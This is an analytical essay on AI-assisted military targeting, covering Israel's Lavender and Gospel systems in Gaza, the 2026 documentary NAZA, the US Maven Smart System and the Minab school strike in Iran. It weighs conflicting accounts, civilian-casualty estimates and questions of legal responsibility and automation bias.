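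The length of Lavender's list can't by itself explain 20-second reviews. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at a time and worked only on the list, they could have checked all 37,000 people in two hours at 20 seconds each, in five days at 20 minutes each, or in 77 days at five hours each. The real times would have been longer because the soldiers had other work, including sites from the Gospel. If the reports are accurate, somebody decided that the attacks should not wait a week or two for better checks.

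Some officers had worried about the software for years. An audit found that one language tool was less accurate than a human officer, and a second audit found that some systems misunderstood Arabic slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, "watermelon", as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't tell which meaning was intended. Meanwhile the unit cut Arabic specialists and hired engineers, who made up 60% of its staff by October 2023. Reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so commanders had no reason to question the algorithm's findings more closely. During the war, soldiers used facial recognition to match people in their homes with photographs in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers pointed out that a correct match didn't show that the man was still an active member.

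Several of these accounts suggest that commanders' rules mattered more than the software. Israel had used the same kind of software in an 11-day war in 2021, when, by its own account, data science helped it hit 450 targets, about 41 a day. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war it attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. The software may have improved, but the orders had also changed after an attack that killed around 1,200 people in Israel. The acceptable number of civilian casualties, which commanders can set without an algorithm, reportedly rose. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the Post that in 2014 it was one for a high-level terrorist. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, put it at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the new war, and The New York Times reported 20.

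Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment combined the two explanations, arguing that looser limits on civilian deaths do more damage when software also speeds up the attacks. This seems right, because a rule that accepts 15 civilian deaths for a junior fighter has little effect if analysts can find only a few junior fighters a week. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued that finding enemy capabilities faster would shorten the war and save lives. The war had lasted 14 months by then, though nobody knows how long it would have lasted without the software.

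The testimony also seems to conflict with the experiment in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from software. This may be because the participants could decide for themselves, while the officers in Gaza reportedly had their superiors' permission to accept the lists.

### The film NAZA and the replies of 2026

In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who had written the Lavender report, and his co-director Rachel Szor released a documentary called *NAZA*, after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers anonymously, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor 2026, *‘NAZA’*). *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer 2026) reports that the officers described a system that used data from thousands of hacked phones, in which picking up the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone was enough to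 trigger an air strike. Abraham told Balmer that the expected number of civilian deaths in a strike could reach 500.

The military first replied on 11 September that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served at all. Later that month i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reported that a military official claimed they had all served in the first of seven stages of targeting and had no access to the later ones. The two replies are consistent only if the official accepted the interviewees' own descriptions of their service. On 1 October the military published a longer rebuttal, which Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026) sets out point by point. The military said that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". It also denied that its directives automatically approved a fixed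 number of civilian deaths, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.

The objection about stages is partly persuasive on civilian casualties, because an intelligence officer may not see what a commander finally decides. It is much weaker on Lavender, because analysts use Lavender in the early stages. Even if the denial of fixed numbers is true, a commander could have assessed each strike individually, as the directives require, and still have regularly accepted 15 or 20 expected deaths. The two sides directly contradict each other on the figure of 500. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports the military's complaint that the film gives no dates, locations or documents for the strikes it describes. That is a serious weakness, since no outsider can check a strike without a date or a place. The military is better placed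 to settle the matter, because it has the strike files.

The film also adds less independent confirmation than readers might expect from the number of interviews. Abraham and Szor write that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. The Post's interviews are better support, although some of the same people may have spoken to both the Post and the filmmakers.

The filmmakers conclude that Israel killed civilians deliberately and point out that a UN commission has described the campaign as genocide. The military rejects both conclusions. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* observes that calculating civilian harm is not evidence of targeting civilians, and notes that one of Abraham's own sources in 2024 had said a strike remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The first point is correct, since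 the law requires an attacker to consider expected civilian harm. The important questions are how accurate the calculation was and how many deaths commanders accepted. Testimony about orders is more relevant to intention. One officer in the film, asked why he had cleared strikes on families he could hear in their homes, said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." It matters greatly whether he was describing his instructions or his own view.

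In the same month, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presented an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Outsiders can reach such a finding only by deciding which account of the facts to believe. Lavender raises fewer legal problems if it is a database that analysts consult than if it is a list of people whom officers bomb after a 20-second check.

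### Counting civilians by counting phones

The Post's sources said the military estimated how many civilians were in an area by combining drone footage with counts of phones connecting to mobile towers. One soldier described a cruder version, which his unit had to use for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the number of people in a district from its phones, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If this occupancy rate was 25% or less, the program showed a green light for the building, which was enough to send the case to a commander for a decision.

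In an invented example, a district has 250 buildings, each home to 40 people, and phone counts suggest that 2,000 of its 10,000 residents remain. Occupancy is 20%, so every building gets a green light, and the formula gives an estimate of eight people in each. That average is correct, but families who stay behind tend to gather where there is water or a cellar. If 50 buildings are full and 200 are empty, a bomb on a full building could hit 40 people, not the estimated eight.

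The error gets worse if the army bombs a building because somebody has just come home. Nobody comes home to a building that stays empty, so all the strikes hit full ones. Ten strikes would then hit buildings with 400 people inside in total, while the formula predicted 80. If the army uses a child's phone to detect that a father is home, the phone is also evidence that a child may be there. Published accounts don't show whether the military relied on the district formula for attacks on family homes, or only in cases like the northern campaign.

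A limit on the percentage of residents present also doesn't limit the number of people in the building. A tower block for 300 residents gets a green light at 20% occupancy, with 60 people inside, while a house for six with three people at home does not.

The soldier pointed out that the phone count missed people whose phones were switched off or out of power, and children who had no phone. If only half the people remaining in the example had a working phone, an uncorrected count of 2,000 phones would mean 4,000 people and a true occupancy of 40%. The soldier thought that without the software the military might have called residents to check whether they were at home, which would have taken far longer but been more accurate.

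The military replies that an interviewee may remember a preliminary estimate for an area without knowing what precautions followed. That is plausible, since American staff also refine their first estimates with local intelligence. But later precautions correct a bad estimate only if somebody finds out who is in the building. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) also examines a tool for estimating how many civilians are in an area before an attack. The group drew partly on operational data that the military had apparently posted online by mistake, so not all the criticism depends on anonymous soldiers. Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

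### Wrong people, permissive rules or too many targets?

A civilian may die in an air strike because somebody mistook him for a fighter, or because a commander accepted his death as the cost of killing someone else. Both are more likely when an army attacks more targets. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on individuals, 10% of the intended targets are civilians, and each strike also kills five bystanders. These strikes would kill 5,100 civilians. The table shows how that total would change if the army changed one of these factors at a time.

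| Change | Civilian deaths | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,100 | |
| No mistaken identifications, so 100 fewer strikes | 4,500 | 12% |
| One bystander killed per strike instead of five | 1,100 | 78% |
| Half as many strikes | 2,550 | 50% |

With these invented numbers, perfect software would save far fewer people than a stricter rule about bystanders. But if strikes killed only their intended targets, every civilian death would result from mistaken identity.

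The 10% figure is most of the public evidence on wrong identification in Gaza. It implies thousands of mistakes on the list, but nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 people on it the army attacked, or how many mistakes analysts caught first. The figure also leaves out cases in which the army correctly identified a fighter but bombed a house he wasn't in. Abraham and Szor say this happened many times but don't give a number.

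The evidence that Israel accepted more civilian deaths is stronger. Reports by three organisations support it, and Mimran, a named former legal adviser, gave the earlier limit. But the reported figure of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike is a maximum, and an average strike may have killed far fewer. If each of the 37,000 people on the list had died in a strike that also killed 15 civilians, 555,000 civilians would have died. That is more than seven times the roughly 73,000 deaths, including fighters, that Gaza's health authorities had counted by September 2026. Most of the people on the list therefore can't have died in strikes that reached the limit.

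The number of targets is well documented because the military announced it. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the 15,000 targets of the first 35 days were more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. He cites a press report that two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, replied that officers had not approved that many. Netanyahu reportedly said that he didn't care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the additional targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of lawful decisions.

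It is hard to say how much of the gap the Gospel filled. At Kohavi's rate of 100 targets a day, it would have found about 2,600 between 7 October and 2 November, less than a quarter of the 12,000 that the military said the system had helped to bomb. Either the system had become much faster or the 12,000 included many targets that analysts already had. Netanyahu's reported answer also complicates Ben Daniel's argument, because a government willing to bomb without targets might have destroyed as much without the software. Its officers, however, would then have had no file to justify each attack.

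UN satellite analysis found that by July 2025 the bombing and fighting had damaged or destroyed about 193,000 buildings, 78% of those in Gaza. Nobody can divide that damage, or the deaths, between the three causes without records of each strike that show the intended target, the checks, the predicted casualties and who died. The assessments the Pentagon released at least made it possible to count the kinds of mistake in American strikes. The Israeli military said in October 2026 that its own assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, but its rebuttal did not break down what had gone wrong in them.

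## What do US strikes that used Maven show?

The Pentagon rarely discloses which of its strikes used AI, but three cases have become public in some detail: an attack on a vehicle in Syria in 2019, a rise in civilian deaths in Somalia after the US military began using Project Maven there, and the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. In Syria and Somalia, the software picked out objects in video. By the time of the Iran war, it was also helping officers plan strikes and prioritize targets.

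### From drone footage to strike plans

Google was Project Maven's first big technology partner. It left in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and Palantir replaced it. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which Shabibi describes as a single tool for viewing and combining many streams of data. The algorithms that detect vehicles and people in images supply only some of that data.

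In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how US forces were using Maven in Iran. By his account, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. For a given target, it identified the friendly unit best placed to attack, then generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank their options, down to the fuel a mission needs.

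An officer could therefore plan an attack on the suspected rocket warehouse in one program in minutes, when this used to take hours or days. But a good plan is not evidence that the warehouse holds rockets. Its classification as a rocket warehouse may come from a database entry that somebody made years earlier.

Large language models have a narrower role, although accounts of it differ. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for the platform. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder, however, states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. US forces hit just over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so Claude would have had to propose nearly all of them. That is hard to believe if, as Albergotti's sources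 say, Central Command took fixed sites from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Dataconomy says only that Maven helped to process 1,000 targets that day. It also cites the Trump administration's total of 11,000 targets for the campaign, many of them identified with Maven's help.

The best-known claim about the platform's speed comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In a 2024 study of the corps, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 2,000 people shared 1,000 targets, there would be two people for each target. Twenty people would have 50 targets each, or about 14 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift. (This is only an illustration, since the number of people who worked on the Iranian targets isn't public.)

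The comparison measures how many targets the staff handled but not how many they got right. It also leaves out the thousands of people who, according to Albergotti, gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build the lists the staff work from. A targeting cell can therefore shrink by 99% even if it takes just as long as before to learn what a building in southern Iran is used for.

More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon has also decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

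### The vehicle near Barisha

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres from his compound, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, so US forces might not have noticed the vehicle without the software. The detection therefore probably led to the helicopter attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. A commander with troops nearby had to guess who was inside, and an unexplained vehicle close to a raid looks dangerous.

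The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book, so for seven years nobody outside the military could ask what the commander had seen on the screen or how he had interpreted it.

The US military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped to find the targets. Airwars notes reports of up to three civilian deaths. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Neither the announcement nor the admission makes clear whether the software contributed to his death. He could have died because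 of a mistaken detection or because he was close to a target Maven had correctly detected.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether software makes targeting safer or more dangerous. Shabibi therefore used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Project Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The death figures are minimum counts of civilians killed, and the rate per strike is calculated from them.

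| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

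Software meant to find more targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but the rules for strikes also changed that year. President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Private contractors also took on a larger role.

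Looser rules alone could explain both the number of strikes and the higher toll per strike. Commanders who no longer need near certainty will approve strikes they would once have refused because the target was in more doubt or more civilians were nearby. The share of harmful strikes also rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

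Trump made the declaration in March 2017, so the "before" period includes roughly eight months under the new rules. Those months would make a better baseline than the full two years, because the main rule change was already in place and Maven was not yet in use. If strikes and deaths jumped in the spring of 2017 and then levelled off, the rules would be the more likely cause, but a further rise as the software improved would make Maven harder to rule out. An immediate effect in December would be surprising, because Manson recounts that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first version.

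Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and on these figures he is right. He does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. Palantir told him that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they are a poor test of it because they begin with early detection software, not the platform that Palantir sells today. Manson says the early software was at times less than 10% accurate in unfamiliar terrain.

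### A naval base that became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation that found a football pitch and playground markings were visible in commercial images by 2018. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

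American targeting records were out of date. The data on the site that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed to Central Command still labelled the building as a military target, and officers there used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

In 2019, at least one analyst recorded that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. But the remark went into a digital tool that was not connected to the database staff use to develop targets, so an officer who opened the target's record in 2026 would not have seen it. A July 2026 letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites press reports that analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years and that nobody updated the database.

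There were also more general warnings. Three sources told CNN that senior officials received messages saying the intelligence on the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed's (2026) summary in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. Analysts couldn't update all of the intelligence before the war began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The officials added the targets to the strike list anyway.

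Intelligence officers are supposed to catch this kind of mistake by checking old DIA data against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources add that people would usually review each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new pictures if something seemed odd. Albergotti suggests that reviewers who didn't compare the pictures had little reason to doubt the label. That excuses someone who only read the file, but it is a much weaker excuse for anyone who looked closely at a recent picture, because a playground beside brightly painted walls looks strange on a naval base even without an older picture for comparison.

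The missiles hit the school at about 11:20 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The war had just begun, and the school was sending its pupils home. Many parents had received half an hour's notice or less, according to Airwars (2026). Airwars lists at least two missiles, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff moved a group of children to the prayer room, which the second missile hit. Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

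A careful casualty estimate would probably not have saved the children, because such estimates are made on the assumption that the target has been identified correctly. A specialist in civilian harm might have questioned the identification. But Torpey reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from any of the Pentagon's teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

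### How many people died?

Early death counts were too high or mixed different groups. In April the prosecutor of Minab county cut the official toll from 168 to 156 after an investigation that included DNA tests. Airwars matched names across many sources. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached almost the same total, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites the highest figure, which came from Iranian state media.

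| Source | People killed |
|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including 120 pupils and a fetus |
| UN mission | 157 |
| Airwars, October 2026 | 157–168, including 123–125 children |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times, March 2026 | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

The most reliable figure is 156 or 157, because it is based on named individuals. The figure of 182 may come from a misunderstanding, since state media had earlier given 168 as the total number of dead, not the number of children.

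The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but also described the site as an active IRGC base.

### What officials said about AI, from March to October

Officials initially pointed to human error. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but that officials thought this unlikely. The Washington Post (2026) reported the same day that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

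A week later, Albergotti went further. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a program could have compared satellite images or searched the internet for the address. Software can do both, but the Minab record passed through an advanced AI platform before the strike, and the platform did not stop it. Whether AI catches an old record depends on whether someone has set it up to look for one.

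In July, CNN's reports shifted attention from the analysts to their commanders. Two of Cohen's sources said that senior commanders had ignored the warnings about old intelligence for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If they are right, people with authority knew that some of the target list was unreliable and accepted the risk, which makes it harder to call the strike a clerical mistake.

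Cohen also reported that the military had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An official replied that the separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage. An outside inquiry is reasonable when several agencies may be at fault, but that doesn't explain why Central Command, which received the findings in April, let only a handful of officers see them while it continued to strike Iran. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit but had released no findings more than 120 days later.

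Bloomberg's investigation of 18 September again linked AI to the strike. Officials involved in the unreleased inquiry described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System by some Central Command personnel. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the platform to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey notes that it isn't clear why.

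Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for what goes into Maven. The reply is fair about the error in the record, because DIA supplied the label and had years to correct it. It is less convincing about users' expectations, because a company that sells a platform for combining intelligence should make clear which checks the platform does not perform, especially to people who will use it to choose targets. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, so the check was at least technically possible.

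On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He is almost certainly right, but this doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report, which concerns what the people involved assumed about the software. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March what part Maven played and had received no public answer.

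The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In March, officials were addressing whether AI had produced the error, which it had not. By September, the question was why nobody had caught it, and reliance on Maven was part of the reason. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) had made this distinction in July, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but sped up its use in decisions and left fewer chances to verify it.

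All these accounts rely heavily on anonymous people who may have interests to protect. An officer who skipped a check has a reason to blame the software. Commanders may prefer to blame an old database, and Palantir has contracts to protect. The satellite images are the strongest evidence, since anyone can examine them. The claim about overreliance is weaker, because outsiders cannot read the report it comes from and know it only through officials' descriptions.

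### When no warning looks like a check

If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff made an error of omission when they saw no alert about the Minab record and took this to mean that the record was sound. But the screen looks the same whether the software has checked a record and found nothing wrong or has not checked it at all.

The difference can be large. Let *b* be the share of records that are wrong and *d* the share of wrong records that the software flags. If it never flags a correct record, the chance that an unflagged record is wrong is

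*b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*).

Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong. If the software flags nine of them (*d* = 0.9), one gets through, and the chance that an unflagged record is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the software doesn't look for errors (*d* = 0), all ten get through and the chance stays at 1%. An officer who thinks the software catches 90% of errors when it doesn't check for any will underestimate that chance about tenfold.

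When a platform like Maven shows satellite pictures, intercepts and database entries on one screen, users can easily make the mistake of assuming that something has compared them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had expected officers to make this assumption. The Minab case also seems to contain an error of commission, because Maven recommended the site for the first day and some staff may have taken the recommendation as further evidence that the site was military.

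In CNN's account, the commanders had received a warning and went ahead because they wanted targets quickly, which fits neither kind of automation bias. Automation bias could still have affected the same strike if the warning covered the whole list while the officers handling individual targets saw nothing unusual. CNN's sources say the warnings were in "critical databases", but one of the most important missing facts is whether they also appeared on the screens of Maven's users. If they did, those users ignored a machine's alert, which is the opposite of relying on the machine too much.

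The distinction also matters for legal responsibility. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. That finding fits a commander who ignored a warning better than a junior officer who wrongly believed the software had checked the file.

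### Would they have checked without Maven?

In 1999 a US strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and had given the military outdated data on it. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

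The planners in 1999 trusted another agency much as some officers in 2026 reportedly trusted Maven. This kind of mistake happened before the software existed, and Central Command might have hit the school without any AI. To show that Maven made the mistake more likely, one would need to know how often staff re-examined old records before and after they got the platform.

Speed is the stronger reason to suspect that Maven mattered. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, while the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time for extra confirmation. But the time saved could have been used to check targets. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a site with a recent picture, 1,000 sites take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 people. The New York Times reports that DIA and its sister agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the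 military's commands. Even if the check took four times as long, a force that had planned its opening attack in advance probably had time for it.

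## Is approving a recommendation the same as judging it?

A signature or a click in a log shows that an officer approved a strike, but not whether the officer judged it. One practical test of judgment is whether the officer would have refused if the target had been wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Several working conditions make officers more likely to approve strikes without judging them, though the evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

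### How judgement can shrink

The most obvious condition is less time per target. Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, and of Maven cutting work on target lists from hours to minutes, are evidence that armies now spend less time. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that General Murray of the US Army expected that commanders' chances to gather people around a map and discuss whether an attack was legal would be "few and far between". The claim that shorter reviews catch fewer mistakes rests mostly on argument. It must be true at the extreme, since nobody can read a target folder in 20 seconds. But the aircraft experiments found only a small effect in their harder, faster rounds, and nobody seems to have published how many wrong targets officers catch in three minutes compared with thirty.

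A number on the screen can pull an officer's own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. The evidence for anchoring in general is good, but its effect on targeting is an inference. Suppose the screen shows six expected civilian casualties in the block of flats, and a late report says that displaced families have moved in. An officer might raise the estimate from six to ten, while a colleague who had seen only the report would have said 30. Anchoring can also help when the number on the screen is accurate and the officer's own guess would have been poor.

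The lack of an independent source is the explanation with the best experimental support. People who could check a robot's opinion only against a fading memory usually gave in, while cadets who could compare an aircraft with a guide seldom accepted wrong advice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends corroborating a machine's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. The corroboration must come from a new source, not from more of the phone records that produced the score. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly argues that the Gospel and Lavender could be a useful starting point if the army had enough analysts to investigate each lead. Investigating a lead requires analysing the data about a man and his house, not only collecting it.

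Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the software. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a system that detects threats from the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian who moves unlike anyone in the training data. If the officer also finds the movement suspicious, the review won't catch the error.

Officers who keep deferring to software may lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, call this moral deskilling. They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by practising it, and conclude that these officers will become worse at judging, even if the software improves their decisions. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of officers. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where one study found that doctors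 became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. Doctors can learn from later tests whether they were right, but targeting officers often never find out, so they may have had less chance to build the skill in the first place.

A headquarters can also divide a decision among so many people that each assumes somebody else has checked. The cases of Minab and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade fit this description, though two cases can't show how common the problem is. Flight-simulator experiments offer some indirect support. People made fewer errors when they were personally responsible for accuracy, but adding a second crew member did not reduce errors.

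### The arithmetic of volume

Small error rates matter more as the list grows. In an invented example, 5% of the proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones on a short list, but only 50% on a list ten times as long, because they have less time for each target.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed targets | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong targets | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong targets caught | 40 | 250 |
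| Wrong strikes | 10 | 250 |

Ten times as many targets lead to 25 times as many wrong strikes. If reviewers had still caught 80% of the wrong targets, there would have been 100 wrong strikes, so volume alone accounts for 90 of the 240 additional ones and weaker checking for the other 150. This increase can be hard to see in percentages. If reviewers pass every correct target, the share of strikes that are wrong rises only from 1.0% to 2.6%, and a commander could truthfully report that more than 97% of strikes hit valid targets.

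With *N* proposed targets, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the number of wrong strikes is

*Ne*(1 − *c*).

To get back to ten wrong strikes on the long list, reviewers would have to catch 98% of the wrong targets. Alternatively, if reviewers still caught half, only 0.2% of the software's proposals could be wrong. Better software could therefore make up for weaker checking, but its error rate would have to fall to one twenty-fifth of what it was. Lengthening the list usually raises the error rate instead, because the added targets have lower scores.

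The drop from 80% to 50% is an assumption, and an army could prevent it by hiring more reviewers. If each review takes 30 minutes, the short list takes 500 hours of work and the long one 5,000. A headquarters that keeps the same staff and deadline has three minutes for each target on the long list.

### Can lawful strikes still destroy too much?

Even if every target were correct, faster target production could do harm. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this speed erodes restraint. The law of war generally doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. A soldier can spare an enemy out of compassion, and a government can hold back to make a later peace easier or, as the Institute for Ethics in AI adds, for no apparent reason. Armies have also held back because they couldn't find enough targets. Shereshevsky imagines analysts who find a hundred lawful targets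 a year and software that finds fifty a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army that attacked all of them might destroy far more than anyone could have when the rules were written, without breaking any of those rules.

Shereshevsky presents this as theory rather than an empirical finding. He and Shany consider several remedies, including a stricter version of proportionality. In one form, a strike planned with decision-support software would be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another form would allow such strikes to harm civilians only when striking a high-value target.

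A threshold for each strike would not solve the problem they describe because, like the old American cut-off value, it would not limit the total. Limiting strikes to high-value targets would do more to reduce it, but Shereshevsky acknowledges that somebody would have to define high value, and the attacker has an interest in a broad definition. He also warns that stricter limits could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians. If the rule applied only to strikes that used software, an army could avoid it by going back to spreadsheets, even if those produced more mistakes. A rule for all strikes would prevent this, though governments would probably be harder to persuade.

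### Would armies have struck as much anyway?

The number of lawful strikes in a campaign can't exceed any of four limits: the lawful targets that exist, those the army has found, those it has the weapons and crews to attack, and those its leaders want to attack. Software that finds targets raises the second limit. Suppose there are 10,000 lawful targets, the army has found 100 and can attack 3,000, and its leaders want to attack 5,000. If software finds the rest, strikes will rise from 100 to 3,000. If the leaders had wanted only 80 strikes, the software wouldn't change the number of strikes.

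Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that destructive capability doesn't automatically lead to its use, because human judgement and legal review intervene at several stages. This argument depends on those stages working, so it is weak where a review takes 20 seconds.

In Gaza, Benjamin Netanyahu's reported complaint about too few strikes suggests that the supply of approved targets was limiting the bombing. Sylvia (2025) concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it, though the army has not let outsiders examine its systems. In Iran, something other than the supply of targets may have set the pace. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the United States credits its systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day.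 If the software kept up its rate, it produced almost three targets for every one attacked.

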